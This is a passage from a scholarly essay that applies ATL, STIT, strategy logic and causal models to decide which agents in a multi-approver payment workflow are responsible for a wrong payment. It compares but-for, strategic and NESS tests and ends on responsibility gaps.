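In ATL, each temporal operator comes with its own coalition operator, and so with its own choice of strategy. This can hide a conflict between goals. Let *out* be true once any payment has gone out. C and H can guarantee that no wrong payment ever goes out, by both blocking. They can also guarantee that some payment goes out, by both passing. So s₀ satisfies

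⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩G¬*harm* ∧ ⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩F*out*

but the two halves rely on different strategies. ATL\* allows any combination of temporal operators after a single coalition operator, so we can ask for one strategy that achieves both:

⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩(G¬*harm* ∧ F*out*)

This is false, because if D writes a wrong payment, the reviewers can release it or avoid the harm but not both. A more reasonable demand is that they stop wrong payments and let correct ones through. If D drafts first and *good* marks the state in which a correct draft is waiting, we can write it as

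⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩(G¬*harm* ∧ (F*good* → F*out*))

The reviewers can meet this demand by passing good drafts and blocking bad ones. The demand also describes their job more fairly than "could have prevented the harm", which they could satisfy by blocking everything.

Some ATL\* formulas have no equivalent in ATL. Alur and colleagues give the example of a formula that is true when an agent can ensure that either requests eventually stop or permission comes infinitely often.

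Strategies for ATL\* goals may also require memory. If its agents see the whole current state, a coalition that can achieve a plain ATL goal can do so with strategies that depend only on that state, so its agents need no record of earlier steps. Suppose, however, that C must eventually check supplier 1 and eventually check supplier 2, and returns to the same waiting state after each check. ATL\* can express this combined goal, and C cannot achieve it without remembering which supplier it has already checked.

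### When neither side can force the result

When agents move strictly one at a time and see everything, if a coalition C cannot force φ, the other agents can together force ¬φ. So if C could not have avoided the harm in such a workflow, the other agents, acting together, could have forced it. This inference does not hold in general.

When agents choose simultaneously, one agent's inability to force an outcome does not imply that the other can prevent it. Herzig and Lorini describe two agents and a plant that survives only if exactly one of them waters it. Agent 1 cannot guarantee that the plant survives, because agent 2 may make the same choice, and agent 2 cannot guarantee that it dies, because agent 1 may make the opposite choice. Each agent has a reply to every choice by the other that saves the plant, but neither can be sure of picking it without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists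 call having such replies β-ability, which is weaker than α-ability, the power to force a result whatever the others do. The operators of coalition logic and ATL express α-ability.

The payment example has no such gap for the harm, because for every coalition, either the coalition can force the harm to be avoided or the remaining agents can force it to occur.

### What the formulas leave out

An ATL formula describes what agents can do from a state, so its truth value at that state doesn't depend on what they go on to do. It therefore omits differences in what agents actually did, which matter to the but-for test in two of the harmful runs. On h₂, D writes a wrong payment, C passes it and H blocks it. On h₃, C blocks it and H passes it. Under the but-for test, C could have prevented the harm on h₂, and H could have done so on h₃.

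However, the two runs are identical sequences of states. The truth of an ATL or ATL\* formula depends only on states and on the powers agents have in them. No such formula can therefore be true of one run and false of the other, so none can identify the right reviewer.

ATL also has no operator for referring to earlier states. At s₃, the wrong payment has gone out and nobody can undo it, so ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬*harm* is false there. To say that D could have avoided the harm, we have to evaluate the formula at s₀ instead.

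### Past-time operators and recorded actions

The second omission is easy to repair. Let Yφ mean that φ was true one step earlier. When the payment has just gone out, the following formula is true:

*harm* ∧ Y⟨⟨D⟩⟩X¬*harm*

A wrong payment has gone out, and one step ago D could have ensured that it wouldn't. For longer runs, an operator O, meaning "at some earlier point", replaces "one step ago". If D drafts first, O⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬*harm* is true at the end of every harmful run.

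Modelling what agents remember at that earlier point requires care. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici (2019), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, observe that in standard ATL\* a nested coalition operator resets the agents' memory, even if the logic otherwise assumes that they remember everything. Suppose C learned on Monday that an account number was false and must decide on Tuesday. A nested formula about C's power on Tuesday would leave out what C learned on Monday. The article studies agents with what it calls truly perfect recall, who keep their earlier observations.

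Past-time operators do not separate h₂ from h₃, since their states are still the same. To separate them, the model has to record actions. The simplest way is to give each of the eight joint actions its own next state, which splits s₁ and s₃ into three copies each and s₂ into two. Each copy is labelled with the actions that led to it, such as *wrong*(D), *pass*(C) and *block*(H). With these labels, ATL and the operator Y are enough to express all three kinds of verdict in a one-step game.

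Take first the claim that D and C made the harm happen on h₁:

*wrong*(D) ∧ *pass*(C) ∧ Y⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X((*wrong*(D) ∧ *pass*(C)) → *harm*)

D and C did these things, and one step earlier it was inevitable that doing them would lead to the harm. Next, the but-for claim about C on h₂:

*harm* ∧ *wrong*(D) ∧ *block*(H) ∧ Y⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩X(*wrong*(D) ∧ *block*(H) ∧ ¬*harm*)

This means that some joint action in which D and H do exactly what they did would have avoided the harm. This is true, because C could have blocked. On h₁, where H passed, the corresponding formula with *pass*(H) is false.

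The approach is clumsy because each formula mentions particular actions. A general but-for formula for one agent has to list every combination of actions that the others might have taken. C's formula lists four combinations, but in a team of ten agents with two actions each, the formula would list 512.

### Fixed actions or fixed strategies

In runs with several steps, "the others acted as they did" can mean that their actions stay the same or that their strategies do. Suppose D writes a wrong payment, C then passes it, and H, who acts last, always copies C. If we keep H's action fixed, H would still have passed the payment after a block from C, so C fails the but-for test. If we keep H's strategy fixed, H would have copied the block and the payment would have stopped, so C meets the test.

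ATL with strategy contexts can express the second reading. Its formulas are true or false relative to a context, which assigns strategies to some or all of the agents. These strategies stay in force until a later operator replaces or removes them, whereas in plain ATL each new coalition operator discards the strategies chosen for earlier ones. The operator ⟨·A·⟩ gives the members of A new strategies and leaves everyone else's unchanged, while ·⟩A⟨· removes A's strategies, so that its members are free to do anything.

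If we put the agents' actual strategies into the context, all three verdicts become short. For a payment decided in one step, they are:

- ·⟩H⟨· ⟨·∅·⟩X*harm*: D and C made it happen, because the harm follows from their strategies even when H is free.
- ·⟩Ag⟨· ⟨·C·⟩X¬*harm*: C could have forced avoidance, with everyone else free.
- ⟨·C·⟩X¬*harm*: C would have avoided it by acting differently, with D's and H's strategies fixed.

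A log of actions does not show the agents' actual strategies, so someone must still supply them. A causal model could provide them, since it specifies how each agent's behaviour depends on everything else. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, show how to turn such a model into a concurrent game structure. In their example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detector signals the obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes and prevents a collision. The assistant would not have braked if the detector had been off, so the detector counts as a cause of the safe outcome. If the assistant's braking is held fixed, however, switching off the detector would not have changed the outcome.

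Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's choice is a cause of an outcome, under a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, exactly when the group has a strategy for avoiding the outcome in the resulting game, provided that the other agents behave as the causal model prescribes. It may be possible to write such a model for human colleagues and conventional software, but it is much less clear how far this can be done for a learned policy.

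### Strategy logic

Strategy logic goes one step further and treats strategies as things one can name. It has variables for strategies, the quantifiers ∃ ("there is a strategy") and ∀ ("for every strategy"), and bindings such as (C, y), which means that C follows strategy y. Let u, v and w be the strategies that D, C and H actually followed. The verdicts from the last list become:

- ∀z (D, u)(C, v)(H, z) X*harm*: D and C made it happen.
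- ∃y ∀x ∀z (D, x)(C, y)(H, z) X¬*harm*: C could have forced avoidance.
- ∃y (D, u)(C, y)(H, w) X¬*harm*: C would have avoided it with the others fixed.

In this notation, the three claims differ only in whose strategies are the actual ones, whose we may choose, and whose must not matter. The notation also makes the order of the quantifiers explicit. Moving ∃y after ∀x ∀z in the second formula gives β-ability, in which C may choose a strategy to suit those of the others.

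Since strategies have names, two agents can also follow the same one. This matters if a firm replaces H with a second copy of the model that runs C. The formula

∃y ∀x (D, x)(C, y)(H, y) X¬*harm*

means that a single strategy, used by both reviewers, avoids the harm whatever D does. It is true, because the strategy can be to block. So the model behind both reviewers could have prevented the harm, although neither copy could have done so alone. Identical copies can also lose power. Herzig and Lorini's two agents can save their plant by agreeing that only one of them waters it, but no shared strategy will save it: two agents that see the same history and follow the same strategy both water the plant or both leave it dry. An ATL coalition operator lets the members use different strategies, so it would overestimate what such a pair can do.

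### Translating coalition logic and ATL into STIT

The STIT formula for what a group could have seen to and the coalition operator look like two ways of saying the same thing. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard made the connection exact. Their translation turns each formula of coalition logic into a STIT formula by three clauses:

- An atom p becomes □p.
- "Not" and "or" stay where they are, and the translation continues inside them.
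- [A]φ becomes ◇[A cstit]Xφ′, where φ′ is the translation of φ.

The last clause translates the coalition operator as "it is possible (◇) that A sees to it (cstit) that φ is true at the next moment (X)". The first clause includes □ because an atom in a STIT model may be true on one history and false on another at the same moment, whereas in coalition logic it is either true or false at a state. Broersen and colleagues proved that a formula of coalition logic is satisfiable, meaning true somewhere in some model, exactly when its translation is.

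The result requires STIT models in which time moves in steps and the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment. The translation also needs the operator X. The formula [A](p ∧ ¬[A]p), where p means that a payment is on hold, describes reviewers who can hold a payment for one more day but cannot then hold it for another. This situation is possible, but without X the translation would treat both days as one moment and require A to see to it that p while being unable to see to it that p.

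The position of X also matters. If we replace ◇[A cstit]X with ◇X[A cstit], superadditivity fails, because two groups might each succeed on some history but never on the same one.

In a companion article, *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) extended the result to ATL. They used Horty's fused operator of long-term ability, which forms a formula that is true if A has a strategy such that φ is true on every history the strategy allows. This is nearly the truth condition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ. One difference, which does not matter for the basic ATL operators, is that a STIT strategy need not specify what to do at moments the strategy rules out, while an ATL strategy covers every situation.

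The embeddings show that, on these restricted models, STIT can express everything that coalition logic can, and strategic STIT everything that ATL can. The reverse does not hold. For coalition logic, Broersen and colleagues note that every translated formula is equivalent to the same formula with □ in front, so at any moment it is true on all histories or on none. But [{D, C} cstit]X*harm* is true on h₁, where D writes a wrong payment and C passes it, and false on h₅, where D writes a correct one. Both histories run through the same moment, so no formula of coalition logic translates into an equivalent of it. STIT adds the ability to describe the choice that the agents actually made.

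Later work has tried to combine both in one language. *Coalition games over Kripke semantics* examines normal coalition logic, which is more expressive than coalition logic. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) split the ATL operators into a quantifier over strategies and a strategic STIT operator, so that a formula can refer to the strategy an agent is following, not only to the existence of one. *CTL.STIT* corrects and simplifies earlier work of this kind.

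The table compares the languages on the three claims an inquiry is likely to make about a group. "Given the strategies" means someone has to supply the strategies the agents actually followed.

| Logic | "Made it happen" | "Could have forced avoidance" | "Would have avoided it with the others fixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIT with ◇ and the Chellas operator | yes, for choices at one moment | yes, for choices at one moment | yes, for choices at one moment |
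| Strategic STIT with only the fused operator | no | yes | no |
| Coalition logic | no | yes, as "can" in the state before the choice | no |
| ATL and ATL\* | no | yes, as "can" in an earlier state | no |
| ATL with past-time operators | no | yes, looking back from the harm | no |
| ATL with past-time operators and recorded actions | yes | yes | yes, with the others' actions fixed |
| ATL with strategy contexts | yes, given the strategies | yes | yes, given the strategies |
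| Strategy logic | yes, given the strategies | yes | yes, given the strategies |

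## Rival tests of whether an agent could have prevented the harm

The logics can express several versions of the claim that an agent could have prevented a harm, but they do not determine which version an investigator should use. Most of the literature relies on the but-for test, the strategic test and the NESS test. These tests can give different results for the same agent in the same run, which is often unclear from the names researchers use for them.

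### Three definitions

Let a be the joint action that the agents actually took at s₀, and suppose that it led to the harm. Let a₋ᵢ be the actions in it of everyone except agent i. Then i meets

- the but-for test if i had an action b such that δ(s₀, (b, a₋ᵢ)) is harmless;
- the strategic test if i had an action b such that δ(s₀, (b, c)) is harmless for every combination c of actions by the others;
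- the NESS test if i belongs to some set of agents whose actual actions guaranteed the harm whatever everyone else did, and the actual actions of that set without i did not guarantee it.

In the actual run of the payment example, D meets the but-for and strategic tests, while the two reviewers, C and H, meet neither. But all three agents meet the NESS test. D's draft and C's pass together guaranteed the harm, and neither did so alone, so D and C meet the test. H meets it too, because the same is true of D's draft and H's pass.

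In a one-step game where each joint action has a single result, an agent that meets the strategic test also meets the but-for test, because an action that prevents the harm whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did. An agent that meets the but-for test also meets the NESS test, because the whole team's actions guaranteed the harm and the others' actions alone did not. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) prove that the strategic test also implies the but-for test in games with many moves, if every agent remembers what it has seen and done.

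The NESS test comes from law, where Hart and Tony Honoré described it and Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Joseph Halpern complains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the test looks formal but never defines "sufficient". The version above defines it using the group operator of STIT logic. A set of actions is sufficient for the harm if the agents who performed them saw to the harm in Chellas's sense.

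### One name, two tests

"Passive responsibility" is the but-for test in De Giacomo and colleagues and a form of the strategic test in Gladyshev and colleagues. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) extend the but-for version to coalitions in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. "Counterfactual responsibility" is also ambiguous. Shi (2023) uses it for the strategic test in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, but Mu and Najib (2026) use "counterfactual dependence" in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* for what would have happened had an agent acted differently, which is much closer to but-for. Baier and colleagues have the clearest names, "causal" backward responsibility for the but-for test and "strategic" backward responsibility for the strategic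 test.

Much apparent disagreement comes from how each test quantifies over the other agents. Two authors can agree about everything an agent did and could have done, yet give opposite verdicts on it. It helps to check the quantifier before taking such a dispute seriously.

### Where the but-for and strategic tests part

The two tests give the same result in the actual run because C, H and D each took the most dangerous action available. Any action that would have prevented the harm given what the others did would therefore have prevented it whatever they did. The tests give different results in two small cases where not every agent takes its most dangerous action.

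In the first, which I will call the vote, the firm adds a third reviewer, K, and releases a payment if at least two of the three pass it. A wrong payment arrives, C and H pass it, and K blocks it, so it goes out. C and H each meet the but-for test, since a block from either one would have stopped the payment two to one. Neither meets the strategic test, because the other two reviewers can always outvote either of them.

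In the other case, C and H each send half of a customer's refund to one of two accounts, without seeing what the other does. The harm is that the halves end up in different accounts, because C picks account 1 and H picks account 2. Either one would have avoided the harm by switching accounts, so both meet the but-for test. Neither meets the strategic test, because neither had a choice that was safe whatever the other did. Baier and colleagues use the same game, matching pennies, to make this point.

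The but-for test is at its best in the vote example. It holds both reviewers who voted to send the wrong payment responsible, because either could have stopped it. The strategic test finds neither responsible, because their colleagues might have behaved worse than they actually did. The strategic test typically errs by excusing everyone else whenever one colleague could conceivably misbehave, and a large team nearly always has such a colleague.

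The refund example favours the strategic test. Under the but-for test, both C and H are responsible, though they did nothing worse than guess wrongly. Baier and colleagues describe the but-for test as giving a coalition hypothetical knowledge of what its opponents will do, which C and H lacked. The strategic test doesn't assume this knowledge, and applying it requires only a description of what the other agents were able to do, not a theory of how they would have behaved. An agent that meets the strategic test also cannot plead that it was relying on somebody else.

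### Dominance and excuses

De Giacomo and colleagues keep the but-for test and add a condition that distinguishes the vote from the refund. One strategy dominates another if it avoids the harm in every situation where the other does. An agent bears inexcusable passive responsibility if the harm occurred and the agent had a strategy that dominates the one it used and, given what the others did, would have avoided the harm.

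In the vote, blocking dominates passing because a block never helps a wrong payment go out, so C and H have no excuse. In the refund, account 2 would have been the right choice for C given what H did, but the wrong one if H had chosen account 1. Neither choice dominates the other, so C and H are both excused.

The article's example is a plant that needs watering exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and rain waters it again in the evening. If the robot had done nothing, the rain would have watered the plant once, as needed, so the robot is passively responsible. But doing nothing would have failed on a dry day, which gives the robot an excuse.

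The same idea applies before the agent acts. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative in every situation. It is best-effort if no alternative is at least as good in every situation and better in some. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent risks passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant, and inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. A dominant strategy may not exist, as in the refund example, but a best-effort strategy always does, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. They conclude that inexcusable responsibility is the most useful notion for an agent deciding what to do.

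I think this is right for the refund and less clearly right for payments, because the answer depends on which harm the modeller specifies. If the only harm is a wrong payment going out, blocking dominates passing, and a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will block everything. But stopping a correct payment might also count as a failure, and C might have to choose without reading the draft. In that case, if H blocks, passing is right only when the draft is correct and blocking is right only when it is wrong, so neither dominates and C has an excuse for passing a wrong payment. If C can read the draft first, C no longer has that excuse, because passing correct drafts and blocking wrong ones dominates passing them all.

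### Overdetermination

Some harms have more than enough causes, as when both reviewers approve the wrong payment. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) uses a simpler example from Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The tests' results depend on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

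| Lethal amount | Meets the but-for and strategic tests | Meets the NESS test | Sees to the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A and B | neither |
| 80 kg | A | A | A |
| 50 kg | neither | A and B | A and B |

The bottom row is hard to accept for anyone who relies on the but-for or strategic test alone. Each company dumped enough to kill every fish in the river, and each can say the other's dumping would have killed them anyway. The top row is just as hard to accept for anyone who relies only on the seeing-to-it test. The NESS column matches what most people would say about all three rivers, which is the best argument I know for the NESS test.

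The last column is Naumov and Tao's seeing-to-it responsibility, which is the deliberative STIT operator with a condition about knowledge that makes no difference here. Their counterfactual responsibility is the strategic test, again with knowledge added. Writing ST for the first and CF for the second, they prove that

CFᵢφ is equivalent to φ ∧ STᵢ¬STᵢ¬φ.

This means that D could have prevented the harm exactly when the harm occurred and D saw to it that D did not see to its absence. In other words, D had a way to guarantee safety and did not take it. Naumov and Tao trace this idea to what the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called forbearing.

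Conversely, ST cannot be defined from CF. Naumov and Tao prove this with two games in which Alice has three actions. One action guarantees p, one leaves p open, and the third, b, guarantees p in the first game but leaves it open in the second. Alice plays b, and p comes true. She saw to p only in the first game, but she had no way to prevent p in either, so every formula built from CF and knowledge has the same truth value in both. Even a complete account of what people could have prevented may therefore leave out what they made happen.

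The NESS test gives a good result in the river case, but it ignores whether an agent had any power over the outcome, so even Beth, the frozen bystander in the shooting case, meets it. It also does not deal well with causes that arrive too late.

### Pre-emption and structural causal models

Suppose the first pass releases the money. C passes the wrong payment at 9:00, and H, not noticing that the money is gone, passes it at 9:05. Only C's pass had any effect, but every test so far gives the same result for both reviewers. Neither meets the strategic test, or the but-for test if we keep the other's action fixed. Both meet the NESS test, H included, because a wrong draft and a pass from H would have been sufficient.

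Philosophers' standard example of pre-emption is Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. One way to handle such cases is to apply the NESS test link by link. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Sander Beckers treats causation as a chain in which each event is a NESS cause of the next. A chain from Billy's throw would have to include his rock hitting the bottle, which never happened.

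Halpern and Pearl's repair uses structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value, and the remaining equations then show what would have followed. For the original payment example, let D = 1 mean that the draft is wrong, and C = 1 and H = 1 that the reviewers pass it. The equation for the harm is

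*harm* := D ∧ (C ∨ H).

Under Halpern's modified definition, the actual values of a set of variables are a cause of the harm if (1) those values and the harm both occurred, (2) the harm would have been avoided had those variables taken some other values, possibly with a further set of variables, the witness, held at their actual values, and (3) no smaller subset of those variables meets the first two conditions. If the witness is empty, the cause is a but-for cause. In the original run, D's wrong draft is a cause by itself, while C's pass and H's pass are a cause only together.

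For the 9:00 case, we add a variable for whether C's pass triggered the transfer and another for whether H's pass did. H's pass did not trigger it, so we may hold that fact fixed. If we then change C's pass to a block, nothing triggers the transfer and the harm does not occur, so C's pass is a cause. H's pass is not a cause, because C's pass triggers the transfer whatever H does.

Baier and colleagues reject this way of singling out Suzy because it requires holding fixed that Billy's rock misses, which nobody chose. They replace the children with two assassins who fire at the same person, each unaware of the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but we would hold both assassins responsible. I find this example convincing about responsibility but irrelevant to causation. Someone tracing why the money moved needs to find C, while an employer deciding whether its reviewers are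 careful enough has no reason to treat C and H differently.

Karimian and colleagues treat the two questions separately. To find causes, they identify the step at which the harm occurred, trace back to the earlier steps that made it possible, and remove every action that the outcome did not require. In one example, where the outcome is an attempted murder, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing.

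| Who | Caused it | Could have prevented it (but-for) |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no |
| The guard | no | yes |

The waiter could not have prevented the attempt because one of the killers would have served the drink a moment later. The guard is not a cause because, in this account, doing nothing never causes anything. That rule is risky when applied to reviewers. If C passes a payment by pressing a button, and no money moves without a press, the pass is part of a cause. If C passes it by letting a deadline lapse, D's draft is the whole cause and neither reviewer is part of it, though they may have been equally inattentive in either system. To include the guard and the reviewers, an account must consider their duties. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) does this by making blame depend on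 which party broke an obligation, prohibition or permission.

### From a causal model to a game

The but-for test is at home in causal models and the strategic test in concurrent game structures. With the translation by Kerkhove and colleagues, one can compare them in the same structure. Take again the H who always copies C, so that H's equation is H := C, and suppose that D writes a wrong payment and C passes it. The construction goes like this:

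1. Divide the endogenous variables into agent variables (D, C and H) and environment variables (*harm*).
2. Rank the agents by who depends on whom. D and C depend on no other agent and move first. H depends on C and moves second.
3. Create a starting state, then a state for each combination of choices by D and C, then a state for each of those combined with each choice by H. That makes 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states.
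4. Let each agent choose any value of its own variable when its turn comes, including values that its equation would not produce. At other times it can only idle.
5. Send every joint action to a new state, so that the structure is a tree.
6. Label each state by imposing the choices made so far as interventions and computing everything else from the equations. The state after D writes a wrong payment and C blocks it already carries the label "no harm", because the equations predict that H will copy the block.

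In the causal strategy profile, every agent does what its equation prescribes, given the choices made before its turn. If everyone follows the profile here, the wrong payment goes out. C's pass is a but-for cause, and blocking is a strategy by which C avoids the harm, provided that the others follow the profile.

Without that proviso, C cannot avoid the harm, because H could stop copying and let the payment through anyway. The construction therefore puts the but-for test inside a game structure, but the strategic test still differs from it as much as before.

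The stated equivalence between causes and strategies also needs qualification. D and C together have a strategy for avoiding the harm, but their two actions are not a but-for cause, because D's alone is enough and the definition requires a cause to be minimal. The proof omits the check for minimality. A companion result, for causes with a witness, says that the cause and witness agents together have an avoiding strategy exactly when the cause is genuine. The direction from strategies to causes fails in the original payment, where H does not copy C. C and H can avoid the harm by both blocking, yet C's pass is not a cause with H's pass as witness, because if H's pass is held fixed, the payment goes out even if C blocks. The direction from causes to strategies is sound.

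Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge further limits of their method. It is useful only when the witness is already known, except in the case of but-for causes. Each game covers one setting of the exogenous variables, and the causal model must be deterministic and acyclic.

### Order of moves

D can no longer prevent the harm once it has submitted a wrong draft, so the result of the strategic test for D depends on the moment examined. Shi therefore considers the whole path the agents took, and counts an agent as counterfactually responsible if the harm occurred and the agent could have ruled it out from some point on that path.

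The order in which agents move still affects the result. Shi's example is the clemency procedure in Montana, where Barry Beach was serving 100 years for murder. The Board could deny or recommend clemency, and the Governor could grant it only if the Board recommended it. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because the Governor could have freed him. The Board is not, because it could not free Beach without the Governor. If the Governor had to decide first, refusing would not make the Governor counterfactually responsible, because the Board could still have denied clemency.

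The reviewers are in the same position if they act in turn, C before H, each seeing what has happened so far. Suppose D writes a wrong payment, C blocks it and H passes it. H meets the strategic test, because H could have stopped the payment by blocking it too. If instead C passes it and H blocks it, C does not meet the test, because when C chose, H might still have passed the payment. Both reviewers make the same mistake, passing a payment that the other blocks, and differ only in when they make it.

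Acting in sequence also complicates what it means to see to a result. Shi requires that the agent could guarantee the result from the start, kept that power throughout, and took the step that ruled out the last alternative. A doctor who ignores a dying patient for six days and cures them on the seventh took the last step, but deserves no credit for guaranteeing a recovery. By the same rule, C does not see to the harm by passing D's wrong draft, because D might have written a correct one. In sequential settings, unlike in Naumov and Tao's one-step games, neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other.

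The but-for test is again difficult to apply because a log does not show the other agents' strategies. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility to an agent on the basis of a log if at least one strategy of the others is consistent with the log and makes the agent responsible. Suppose the log shows that C passed a wrong payment and then H passed it too. C is passively responsible because H may have been copying C, even though the log is equally consistent with H passing everything, in which case C would not be responsible.

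The but-for and strategic tests give the same result for the last agent to act, because the others' actions are by then settled and visible. If a human gives the final approval after several AI agents have acted, an investigator who applies the strategic test will in effect hold the human to the stricter but-for standard, while excusing each earlier agent whenever someone later could have let the harm through.

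## Groups, gaps and shared responsibility

In the payment example, D is the only single agent that meets the strategic test, but C and H meet it as a pair, so an investigator has to test groups as well. As Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues define it in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), a group is responsible for a harm if

1. the harm occurred;
2. at some point in the run, the group had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did;
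3. no smaller group within it had such a strategy at any point in the run.

Five of the seven possible groups in the payment example meet the first two conditions: {D}, {C, H}, {D, C}, {D, H} and the whole team. Only {D} and {C, H} also meet the third.

*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) defines a coalition as blameable if the outcome came about and the coalition could have prevented it. Without a third condition, {D, C} is blameable, although C adds nothing to what D could have done alone. D together with any uninvolved agent in the model, such as an office cleaner, is also blameable. In a team of ten, all 512 groups that contain D would be blameable.

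The third condition covers the whole run, which matters when the power to prevent harm shifts along the way. Suppose the manager M first picks the strict release rule, and D, C and H then let a wrong payment through. M and C were a minimal preventing pair before M's choice, but after it C could have prevented the harm alone. The condition therefore holds C responsible alone and not the pair {M, C}, which seems right, since M had already done M's part. Yazdanpanah and colleagues state as a theorem that a group is responsible in hindsight exactly when it was a minimal preventing group at some state of the run. Every responsible group was indeed such a group at some state, but the converse fails because {M, C} was one before M's choice and is not responsible.

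In *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, Bulling and Dastani also define a stricter notion. They call a coalition "weakly responsible" if it is a minimal coalition that could have prevented the outcome, and responsible only if every coalition that could have prevented the outcome contains it. {D} and {C, H} have no member in common, so no group is responsible for the wrong payment in the strict sense. In the paper's example, two drivers crash because neither waits, and a relative of the second driver could have prevented the crash by poisoning that driver beforehand. Each of the three alone is a minimal group, so although minimality removes superfluous members, it can still include people whose only means of prevention was outrageous.

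### From the pair to its members

Suppose C passes the wrong payment and H blocks it, but it still goes out under the lax rule. The minimal groups are again {D} and {C, H}, because they depend on what the agents could have done, not on what they did. H now belongs to a responsible group despite having done what the pair's strategy for preventing the payment required. Holding each member of {C, H} individually responsible would therefore mean blaming H for C's pass.

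Bulling and Dastani's notion of a crucial member adds a little more detail, though it too describes only the members' power. C is crucial to the pair because nobody else could take C's place beside H, and H is crucial for the same reason. The pair as a whole is replaceable, since D could have prevented the harm without it.

Minimal groups can also overlap. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use an example in which four community leaders each drop a pill into a king's wine. Two pills contain poison and two contain an antidote that is deadly in excess, and the king dies. No leader could have saved him alone, but any of four minimal groups could have. One leader belongs to three of these groups, and the others belong to two each. Assigning a larger share of responsibility to the leader in three groups would require a further rule for dividing it.

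### Outcomes for which nobody answers

A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent passes the chosen test. Writers also use the phrase when the agent who would normally answer for an outcome is not a moral agent, as with a small child or, on many views, an AI system. The two kinds of gap can combine. If a firm excludes D because it regards D as a tool that cannot bear responsibility, nobody passes the strategic test, since C and H each fail it.

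Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study gaps that come from the structure of a decision. Their main example is the launch procedure for Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President either refuses or authorises a launch. If the President authorises it, two officers must simultaneously turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both. Like Shi, they hold an agent responsible if it met the strategic test at any point on the way to the outcome.

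If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are responsible, since each could have prevented the launch. If the country is under attack and the President does not authorise a response, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might not have turned the key. There is also a responsibility gap if the President authorises the launch and an officer refuses, because neither officer could guarantee that the other would turn the key.

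Naumov and Tao call a yes-or-no decision mechanism gap-free if, whichever way the decision goes, at least one agent is responsible for the outcome. They prove that when everyone can see what has happened so far, the gap-free mechanisms are exactly the "elected dictatorships". In an elected dictatorship, every path through the decision contains a point at which one agent, the dictator, can guarantee either outcome. The dictator may differ from path to path.

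One half of the proof is immediate, because a dictator could have prevented whatever happened. The other half starts from a path without a dictator, at the first point where any agent can guarantee an outcome. Suppose that agent can guarantee a no but not a yes. The agent can keep that power until the decision ends in a no, and meanwhile nobody else can guarantee a yes. The others can also act so that the agent never gains the power to guarantee a yes. The decision then ends in a no that nobody could have prevented, which is a gap.

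A mechanism can be gap-free without looking dictatorial. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean may decide a question or refer it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean could have decided the question either way, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are never individually responsible.

When agents lack information, Naumov and Tao require a responsible agent to know how to prevent the outcome. Bob, who draws one of two straws from Alice's hand, has a winning move but does not know which it is, so he is not responsible for losing. A mechanism is still gap-free if every path has a dictator who knows how to guarantee each outcome, but the converse no longer holds, because some gap-free mechanisms have no such dictators. Every gap-free mechanism does satisfy a weaker condition, that every path has an agent who knows how to guarantee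 one outcome and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing which strategy it is. This condition does not rule out gaps. If Bob may also concede, the game satisfies it, but nobody is responsible when he draws the short straw.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions. Naumov and Tao give a gap-free mechanism with a third option, "maybe", that has no dictator anywhere. The theorem also requires somebody to be responsible for good outcomes. In the payment example, D could have prevented every harm, but no single agent could have forced one, so there is a "gap" whenever all goes well. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) counts only undesirable outcomes, and also treats an agent as responsible if the agent saw to the outcome in the STIT sense. Under this definition, the missile procedure is gap-free if a launch is the only bad outcome.

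### A pipeline with several approvers

Many firms require more than one approval before making a payment. The next table shows which approvers meet the strategic test for each result, whether the payment was right or wrong. It assumes at least two approvers who choose simultaneously.

| Release rule | Payment goes out | Payment does not go out |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must pass it | all of them | none |
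| One pass is enough | none | all of them |
| Two of three must pass it | none | none |
| One named approver decides | that approver | that approver |

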